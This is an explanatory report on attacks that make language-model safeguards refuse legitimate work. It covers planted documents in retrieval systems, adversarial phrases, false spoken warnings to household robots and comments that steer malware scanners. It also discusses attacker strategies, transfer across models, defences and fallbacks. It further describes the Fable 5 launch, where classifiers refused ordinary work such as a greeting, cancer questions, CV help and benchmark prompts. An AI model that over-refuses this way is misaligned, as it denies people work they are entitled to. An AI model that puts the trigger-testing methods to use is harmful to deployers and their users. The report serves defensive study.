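### Testing on an ordinary account

Anyone can buy access to the models behind most commercial services. An attacker who wants to stop a company's assistant can test triggers on their own account, and the company sees nothing until the attack begins. This matters most for an attack like jamming, which takes thousands of questions for each planted document. Sending that many odd questions to the company's service might alert the company, but if the assistant runs on a public model, the attacker can build a rough copy and question that instead.

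The attacker also needs to see whether a trigger worked. Most of Claude Fable 5's classifiers notify the user when they block a request, and another Claude model answers instead. At the launch in June 2026, however, one safeguard made answers less useful without telling the user, for example by changing the prompt. Anthropic intended it to hinder people who used Fable 5 to develop competing models. The company expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026).

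Anthropic made the safeguard visible after complaints, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Its announcement warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. The warning was about jailbreaks, but a visible block is just as useful to an attacker who wants to cause blocks.

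An attacker who tests triggers on a provider's model risks detection, because the provider sees the tests. An account that keeps sending triggers will accumulate flagged requests, which can lead to warnings and suspension. The attacker can avoid this by testing on an open model they run themselves, but the trigger may not work on the model the target uses.

### Paying for the search once

Jamming used about 3.5 million tokens per document in Li and colleagues' tests. If one such document worked on 1,000 services, that would be about 3,500 tokens per service. A TabooRAG document took only about 17,000 tokens, so an attacker could feasibly write a separate one for each popular model. A shared model therefore saves attackers the most money when each document takes many tokens to produce.

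Attackers can also reuse what they learn when services don't share a model. Li and colleagues took the strategies that GPT-5.2 had collected while writing documents for one set of questions and gave them to five weaker models, which wrote documents for another set. The strategies raised the weaker models' success rates against GPT-5.2 by 8.3 to 13.9 percentage points. A fixed list of 20 strategies worked almost as well as one that kept growing.

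### Why services on one model respond differently

Two services on the same model usually give it different instructions, and that difference alone can stop some triggers from working. Li and colleagues replaced their assistants' prompt template with two others and repeated the attacks. The table shows the average share of answers to the NQ questions that were blocked across the nine models.

| Attack | Original template | Another general template | Safety-focused template |
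|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 32.9% | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| TabooRAG | 68.3% | 65.0% | 68.7% |

Jamming lost about three quarters of its effect when the prompt template changed, although the models stayed the same. Its search finds gibberish that works with one particular prompt, so a trigger that works in testing may fail against a company whose prompt the attacker can't see. TabooRAG's documents contain a claim that makes sense under any template, and changing the template made little difference.

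Services also differ in whether the trigger reaches the model. On the MS-MARCO questions, TabooRAG blocked 54.9% to 86.9% of GPT-5.2's answers, depending on how the system searched its collection and ranked the results. The difference came mostly from retrieval, since the systems found the planted document for 57.5% to 90.8% of questions.

A deployer can add its own filter, which may remove a trigger that reaches the other services. Deployers also move to new model versions at different times, so services that nominally share a model may be running different versions. Model output is also partly random, so the same text with the same settings may produce a refusal at one service and an answer at another.

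### How correlation changes the size of an outage

Suppose *N* services read a trigger and each has a probability *p* of halting. The average number of halts is *Np*, whether or not the services share a model. Sharing a model changes how much the number of halts can vary around that average.

The pairwise correlation, *r*, measures how closely the services' responses agree. It is 0 if one service's halt tells us nothing about the others, and 1 if they either all halt or all continue. Each service contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs adds *rp*(1 − *p*). The variance of the number of halts is therefore

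*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is the square root of this. For 1,000 services that each halt with a probability of 2%, it comes to:

| Correlation | Average number of halts | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | About 4 |
| 0.1 | 20 | About 44 |
| 1 | 20 | 140 |

With no correlation, almost every trigger halts between 10 and 30 services. With complete correlation, 98% of triggers do nothing and the other 2% halt all 1,000 services. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the standard deviation of the number of services halted ten times as large as with no correlation, because each of the nearly one million ordered pairs of services adds a little to the variance.

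### An attacker chooses the trigger

This calculation assumes the trigger is chosen at random, which is reasonable for an accident. A deliberate attacker tests triggers on their own account until one works, then plants that one. At a success rate of 2%, this takes 50 attempts on average.

The probability that two services both halt is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). Dividing by *p* gives the probability that another service halts if the attacker's own copy did:

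*p* + *r*(1 − *p*).

If the correlation is 0, the test is useless and the trigger still halts about 20 of the 1,000 services. If it is 0.1, the expected number rises to about 118, and if it is 1, all of them halt. Correlation makes the outcome of an accident more variable without changing the average, but it also raises the average for an attacker who tests first. The attacker can improve the odds further by testing on several accounts with different prompts, and can also choose when to attack.

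Li and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the correlation for TabooRAG. They counted how many of the nine models each document blocked, and the variance of this count was 3.2 times what it would have been if the models had responded independently. Setting 1 + 8*r* equal to 3.2 gives a correlation of about 0.28 between different models. The correlation was about as strong when they kept only one model from each of six families, so buying models from different developers wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

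Li and colleagues tried to predict which documents would block each model. The other models' responses predicted this well, but a program that looked only at the wording did no better than chance within a given model and question set. This suggests the models weren't simply reacting to the same alarming words.

The best evidence on services that share a model comes from Li and colleagues, who ran their whole attack five times and wrote new documents each time. On HotpotQA, where GPT-5.2's system always retrieved the planted document, the attack's success rate varied by about two percentage points between runs. It would have varied by about 4.5 points if chance had decided every question afresh, so most questions must have had the same outcome each time. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.8 between the same question's outcomes in different runs.

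Suppose a document works on 70% of services on average. If it also worked in the attacker's own test, it should work on about 78% of services that run a different model from the one tested, and about 94% of those that run the same model. The 94% figure is probably too high for real services, because the repeated runs all used the same prompt and search system.

### Do different models help?

Li and colleagues also tested the advantage directly. They used the NQ questions to make a set of TabooRAG documents for each of the nine models, then tried each set on all nine. The table gives the results for four of the sets and the average across all nine.

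| Model the documents were for | Blocked on that model | Average on the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 77.6% | 72.4% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 54.0% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 60.1% |
| Average of all nine | 70.5% | 63.3% |

The attacker gained about seven points from testing on the same model the target used. That is less than the estimate above suggests, partly because the attacker tested in a simplified copy of the target system with invented documents, and partly because the target system sometimes failed to retrieve the planted document.

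The advantage was largest for GPT-5.2, which also wrote the documents in this experiment. When the smaller Qwen3-32B wrote them, the averages were 66.5% on the intended model and 63.0% on the others. Documents written for Llama 3 worked better on GPT-5.2 (83.3%) than on Llama 3. Switching from one of these models to another would give a company little protection against TabooRAG.

Zhang and colleagues' phrases gave very different results. The table compares phrases they made for each model with those they had made for Llama Guard 3.

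| Model under attack | Phrases made for it | Phrases made for Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 65.8% |
| Vicuna | 99.9% | 54.8% |
| Llama Guard 1 | 96.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.5% | 0.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that phrases transfer better between models with similar designs or training data. The results for Llama Guard 2 and 3, which both derive from Llama 3, fit this conclusion. But the phrases worked twice as often on Vicuna, a chat model, as on the first Llama Guard, so similarity can't be the only factor. Vicuna may be easier to disrupt. GPT-4o was hard to attack even when the search used GPT-4o itself, so the 0.7% reflects its general resistance as well as its difference from Llama Guard 3.

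Even so, a phrase can lose most of its effect between two classifiers from the same company, as in the drop from 98.8% on Llama Guard 3 to 27.8% on the first Llama Guard. Shi and colleagues' altered pictures almost never worked on a second classifier.

Using different models therefore helps against triggers that exploit one model's quirks, such as meaningless phrases and altered pictures. It helps much less against triggers that rely on something most models treat as risky, such as revealing a name that a court has supposedly protected.

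But a trigger doesn't always transfer between models that consider the same things dangerous. On the NQ questions, MutedRAG's openly harmful request blocked 74.8% of Llama 3's answers but only 5.6% of GPT-5.2's. Using different models across services would help against this attack because models differ in how they treat planted text.

Using different models also gives only limited protection, though the experiments don't measure this limit. An attacker who finds a trigger for each of three popular models could plant all three on the same web page. The attacker would need three searches, which is a real obstacle if each takes millions of tokens but hardly one if each takes 17,000.

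### False alarms in antivirus software

Antivirus companies have had the same problem for years, since millions of computers rely on one company's list of threats. On 21 April 2010, McAfee released an update that mistook svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, for a virus. The antivirus program quarantined the file on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, and many of them kept restarting or lost their network connections. The failures were accidental, but they were very highly correlated because the affected computers had the same antivirus program, update and version of Windows. Computers with other versions of Windows were mostly unaffected.

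Someone may also have caused false alarms on purpose. In August 2015, Reuters reported claims by two unnamed former employees of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, that it had secretly tried to make rivals' products flag harmless files. They said Kaspersky staff had added malicious-looking code to common files and submitted them anonymously to VirusTotal, a service through which antivirus companies share suspicious files, in the hope that rivals' products would flag the clean originals as well as the altered copies. Kaspersky denied the claims, and they remain unproven.

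If the method worked as the former employees described, it exploited a source that the antivirus companies shared, so the differences between their products didn't protect them. Language model developers could likewise copy the same mistake into otherwise different systems if they train their safeguards on the same public examples or on the output of one another's models.

### The refusals at the launch of Claude Fable 5

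The wrongful refusals after the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 are the closest recent case involving language models, though no attacker caused them. They weren't entirely accidental, because Anthropic had knowingly chosen a wide safety margin. Anthropic later explained that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards.

Anthropic admitted to The Register that it had made the safeguards too strict. Claburn's article there reports that Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, found that the classifier fired at the start of essentially every session on his account in Claude Code. In one session he had typed only "hello!", and the model had not read any files. An immunologist complained that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, and another user couldn't get help editing a CV for a job in application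 security.

The greeting alone probably didn't trigger Famulare's refusals, because Fable 5 would then have failed for a huge number of users. Something else about his account or its settings must have contributed, but Claburn doesn't identify it. The case suggests that the same words won't always get the same response, even from a single classifier.

Fable 5 responded consistently to whole categories of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, it switched to Opus 4.8 in every case.

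Most users who met a refusal still got an answer from the weaker model, so their service got worse but didn't stop. The damage was also very uneven, because the safeguards blocked almost all biology questions but, according to Anthropic, triggered in few sessions overall. If 1,000 services had switched to Fable 5 that week, and 40 of them were for biologists, those 40 would have lost the new model for nearly all their work, while most of the others would have been barely affected.

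In an accident of this kind, whether a service is affected depends largely on its subject. An attacker might be able to affect services on other subjects by planting content. Fable 5's classifiers also check the pages and files the model reads, so a recipe assistant that opened a page with a planted question about viruses might be treated like a virology laboratory's assistant.

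## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

No published test has found a defence that reliably prevents induced refusals, and some defences made the safeguard worse at its ordinary work. Deployers can limit the damage by planning for refusals, for example by sending refused work to another model or a person. These plans are mostly sensible, but hardly anyone has tested them against an attacker.

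Raising a safeguard's threshold for blocking is the easiest way to reduce false positives, but it lets more harmful requests through. Attacks that cause refusals therefore put developers under pressure to make a change that helps people who write jailbreaks.

### Defences against short phrases

Zhang and colleagues tested their phrases against two existing defences designed to stop jailbreaks. Random perturbation randomly changes parts of each request, in the hope that a phrase found by careful search will stop working when its exact wording changes. Resilient optimisation searches for text that counteracts the attacker's.

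At best, the defences cut the phrases' success rate from more than 96% to about 40%, but they also made the safeguards much less accurate. Even without an attack, the safeguards caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

If a service received 10,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, a safeguard with those error rates would miss more than 70 of the harmful requests and block at least 990 of the harmless ones. At Llama Guard 3's usual rate of about 1%, which comes from a different test, it would wrongly block about 99. Those error rates would therefore leave the service worse off on every day without an attack.

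Misses and false positives both increased, presumably because scrambling a request also removes information the classifier needs. A higher threshold would have caused more misses but fewer false positives. A defence designed to reduce false positives might do better, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test one.

They recommend ordinary precautions instead, such as protecting computers against break-ins and phishing, and checking the whole system by hand when many requests fail. Because their attack depends on a changed prompt template, a deployer could also compare the template with a trusted copy each time the program starts, which would reveal any added phrase without affecting the safeguard. This wouldn't help a user whose template was already malicious when they downloaded it.

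### Defences against planted documents

Li and colleagues tested six defences against TabooRAG, the attack that plants false warnings in an assistant's document collection. The table shows the share of GPT-5.2's answers that the attack still blocked.

| Defence | NQ | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Reword the question before searching | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
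| Remove retrieved documents that contain instructions | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Remove retrieved documents that seem irrelevant | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Check whether the documents justify a refusal | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Reject implausible new documents | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Reject new documents that resemble fake news | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

Rewording the question should make it harder for the system to find a document written around the original wording. Rewording helped a lot on MS-MARCO but hardly at all elsewhere, perhaps because TabooRAG's documents already contain several versions of the question.

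The filter for planted instructions was Prompt-Guard, the Meta classifier from the earlier tests. There it checked only new documents as they entered the collection, but here it checked every document the search returned. This worked less well. On HotpotQA, TabooRAG blocked 83.1% of answers, compared with 76.0% when the filter checked only new documents. Li and colleagues explain that a filter applied to everything can remove useful documents and leave the planted one in place.

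For the relevance check, GPT-5.2 scored how well each document matched the question, and the system dropped those that scored below half. The attacker writes the malicious document to match the question, so a high score doesn't distinguish it from a harmless one.

The check on refusals used a second model to read the question, the documents and the reply. If nothing in the documents supported the refusal, it didn't count as a success for the attacker. The check changed the results by at most 2.5 percentage points, close to the normal variation between runs. The planted document gives an invented reason to refuse, and the second model accepts it too. The check might work better against jamming, whose gibberish gives no reason, but Li and colleagues report it only for TabooRAG.

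The researchers set the plausibility filter so that about 95% of clean passages would pass. On the NQ questions, 96.3% of the attack documents, which contained invented warnings, also passed. Made-up files, events and dates made the warnings plausible. When the researchers told the attacking model to leave those details out, only 14.8% of its documents passed. But such details can be checked, and a system that looked up whether an official warning existed might catch documents this filter misses. The study didn't include such a system.

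The fake-news filter was the most effective on NQ and HotpotQA but did little on MS-MARCO, where the attack documents read less like news. It used the same 95% setting, so it would also reject about one honest document in 20, or about 500 a month for a website that received 10,000 honest contributions. Li and colleagues don't report how many ordinary answers would suffer under the defences that act after a user asks a question.

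Jamming documents contain gibberish, which a perplexity filter can detect. MutedRAG documents also had distinctive perplexity scores, but TabooRAG's scores overlapped with those of clean documents, so a filter strict enough to catch TabooRAG would also remove many clean documents.

Another defence, which wasn't among the six, would be for the assistant to answer the question from each document separately and then compare the answers. If only one of five documents was planted, the other four answers would be unaffected. The service would need about five times as many model calls, and it would do badly on questions that require facts from several documents.

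### Telling a robot to distrust its microphone

Steinberg and Gal gave their simulated household robot seven prompts. One was ordinary, and each of the others added a rule about how to treat warnings the robot heard. The table averages the results across the four models for the five most effective false warnings. Disruption includes needless alerts and acknowledgements as well as stops.

| Added rule | Stopped | Any disruption |
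|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on the registered operator's voice | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Continue cautiously and alert the operator | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Ignore warnings from the microphone | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Wait for three consistent signals within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% |

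The averages don't show that some rules made individual models stop more often. The camera rule raised InternVL3.5's stops from 45% of trials to 71%, and the voice rule raised Qwen3-VL's from 84% to 94%. A model that receives only a transcript can't recognise voices, so it had no way to apply the voice rule. The rule about three signals produced the fewest stops, but an attacker with a loudspeaker could play three warnings.

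Some models stopped less often but were unhelpful in other ways. Under the rule to ignore the microphone, Qwen stopped in 10% of trials, but in another 88% it acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task. Steinberg and Gal attribute 31.5 percentage points of the disruption to the attack, which implies that Qwen would have failed to advance its task in about two thirds of trials even without an attack.

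The same rule also makes the robot ignore real emergencies. Steinberg and Gal found that under this rule, less than 7% of the response to genuine hazards remained in each of the four models, and only 0.6% in GPT-5 Nano. These figures probably overstate the rule's effect, because the models seldom stopped for a spoken report of danger under any prompt. But a household robot that ignores a shout about a child in its path is clearly worse, even if it finishes more tasks.

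Steinberg and Gal therefore recommend changes outside the prompt, such as verifying the speaker's voice before the audio becomes text, or giving the robot a separate safety system that doesn't depend on the language model. If a physical sensor or button can always stop the motors, it is less risky for the model to be more sceptical of voices. They haven't tested any of these changes. They also considered training the model to continue after a false warning, but this could weaken its response to real ones, and the developer would have to repeat the training for every new model.

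### Cleaning up what the model reads

Removing a known trigger from the input takes almost no resources. It probably protected TomWikiAssist from the second attempt with Anthropic's test string, before Anthropic's patch made such filtering unnecessary. Removal doesn't work against triggers the deployer hasn't seen, such as the new text that TabooRAG produces for every question.

Filtering also works only if it covers all the text that reaches the model. According to the coding session on Traces, Clawdbot's filter changed the string in the user's current message but not in the stored history. A string already in the history could therefore still have stopped Claude, and perhaps so could one in a web page the agent fetched.

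A deployer can also label outside text as data, so that the model is less likely to treat it as a request. The closest test of this is the robot study, where labelling each speaker as verified or unknown clearly helped only one of the four models. Labels are unlikely to help much against TabooRAG, because its documents aren't written as requests.

A separate classifier may not use the deployer's labels. A provider could make its classifier more lenient towards forbidden text in files and web pages, which would prevent many induced refusals. But a user could then put a harmful request in a file and ask the model to read it, so the provider would again be reducing false positives at the risk of more jailbreaks.

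Clearing the whole conversation after a refusal is simple but throws away the agent's progress. Removing only the item that caused the refusal keeps most of the work, if the deployer can tell which item is responsible. When an agent reads one page at a time, the latest page is usually the likely cause. If it has loaded 100 files at once, its software could test half of them and keep halving the group that contains the trigger, which would find a single trigger in about seven requests. But some of those requests would contain the trigger, and each refusal could count against the deployer's account.

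Keeping items apart from the start is often better. If a scanner sends packages to the model in batches of 50, one planted comment can prevent the analysis of all 50, whereas a scanner that sends each package separately loses only one. Separate requests cost more because each one repeats the instructions, and the model can no longer notice that two packages work together. Separation limits the harm to other people's work, but the attacker can still prevent the analysis of the package that contains the trigger. No published experiments appear to measure how well separating items or cleaning the history works during an attack.

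### Sending refused work to another model

Anthropic now widely uses fallback models. In 2025, it advised developers who often got refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to try switching to the older Sonnet 4 themselves, according to its *Handling stop reasons*. For the Fable models, Anthropic's own applications send blocked requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity to the older Opus 4.8, unless the user has turned switching off.

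Developers who call Fable from their own software can ask Anthropic's API to retry a blocked request on another model. When Anthropic wrote its billing guide, requests could switch only from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and only on Anthropic's own API and its platform on Amazon's cloud. The reply indicates when a switch has happened. Users of Opus 5 and 5.5 can edit a blocked message and try again, or choose a less capable model.

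A fallback model avoids much of the trade-off between false positives and misses. Anthropic chose Opus 5 as the fallback for biology because it is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and so can give a malicious user less help. A student whose harmless question is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, and the classifier still keeps dangerous requests away from Fable 5.

A fallback has three weaknesses against an attacker. First, the request still contains the trigger. Opus 5 has its own safety classifiers, so a strong enough trigger can stop both models and leave the user without an answer. Using a model from another developer would help against some triggers but not against TabooRAG, whose documents usually make several models refuse.

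The second weakness matters most for malware scanners. By planting a comment that sends the file to a weaker model, an attacker can choose which model examines it, and he can test his malware against that model through his own account. The scanner would return a normal verdict, so its owner might not notice that the stronger model never finished the analysis. A careful deployer would record each switch and treat a "clean" verdict from the weaker model as less reliable.

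The third is cost. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, in order "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to the biology classifier and to two others that protect against copying Claude or developing competing models. It makes sense against someone who sends thousands of jailbreaks from their own account, but when an attacker triggers the block by planting content in a victim's requests, the victim pays any charge.

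The retry also costs money. Anthropic offers a credit that lowers the retry's price, and AWS offers one to customers who buy Claude through its Bedrock service. AWS doesn't issue the credit if the original request didn't use any stored, already processed text, so a service that sends all new material each time would pay the full price twice.

### Counting refusals across customers

A deployer sees only its own refusals, but a provider can see a pattern across thousands of services. Suppose 1,000 customers each send 1,000 harmless requests a day, and the classifier normally blocks one in 2,000. The provider expects about 500 refusals a day, and this total typically varies by about 22 by chance. If a planted page causes one extra refusal at each of 200 customers, none of them would notice anything unusual, but the provider's total would rise to about 700, far outside the normal range.

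Real traffic varies much more than this, for example when a news story makes many people ask about a virus. The provider would therefore also need to look for text that the blocked requests have in common. It could then remove that text from everyone's requests, if it was sure the text served no purpose in real attacks. If it set the classifier to ignore the text instead, jailbreakers might find a way to use the text to get harmful requests past the classifier.

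This method detects refusals, so it would miss the vague replies that DEJA causes and many of the "I don't know" replies that TabooRAG causes. Providers may already use a similar method, but none appears to have published a test of it against induced refusals.

### Failing open or closed

The best response to a refusal depends on what happens while the system waits. For a malware scanner, failing closed is usually better, because the company can keep using the old version of a package until someone examines the new one. The exception is an update that fixes a security hole, because the company remains exposed until the update is installed.

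ESET advises companies to find out in advance what their AI tool inspects, how much its verdict counts and what happens if it can't finish. It also advises treating missing output as a reason for further checks. For the scanner, that means blocking the package until a different kind of check clears it. A refusal can be a sign of malware, since very few legitimate programs contain a request for help with a nuclear weapon.

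With a customer assistant, by contrast, holding back a request can be dangerous. Suppose a bank's assistant reads a customer's recent payments before it answers. A thief who has stolen her card sends her a penny with a trigger in the payment reference. When the customer asks the assistant to block the card, the trigger makes the safeguard refuse. If the system fails closed, the thief can keep using the card. If it fails open and carries out any request the safeguard couldn't assess, someone who breaks into an account could plant a trigger to get a large transfer approved.

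The bank can avoid this by deciding separately for each action. Blocking a card is urgent and easy to reverse, so an ordinary button that doesn't involve the language model should always do it. A transfer is hard to reverse and can wait for a person. For general questions, the assistant can give the customer a phone number or a link to the bank's help pages, which takes her some time but doesn't remove the safeguard.

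### Flooding the reviewers

Sending refused work to people gives the attacker another target. ESET warns that attackers could steer AI agents towards actions that require human review and exploit the delay.

Suppose an attacker publishes 200 harmless packages that contain triggers, along with one malicious package. At 15 minutes each, the harmless packages alone would take 50 hours to review, or just over two days for three reviewers working eight hours a day. Meanwhile, legitimate updates wait in the same queue, and the reviewers come under pressure to approve packages after a quick look. Steinberg and Gal expect a similar problem with robots, whose operators may learn to ignore alerts after too many false ones.

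Automated checks can shorten the queue. Once a reviewer has identified a trigger, the company can strip it from all the waiting files and send them back to the scanner. The reviewer shouldn't approve the whole group after finding one harmless file, because the same comment can sit above different code. The company can also run conventional malware detection on every file first and limit how many places in the queue each publisher takes up. An attacker can still flood the queue by varying the triggers and using more accounts, but this is harder.
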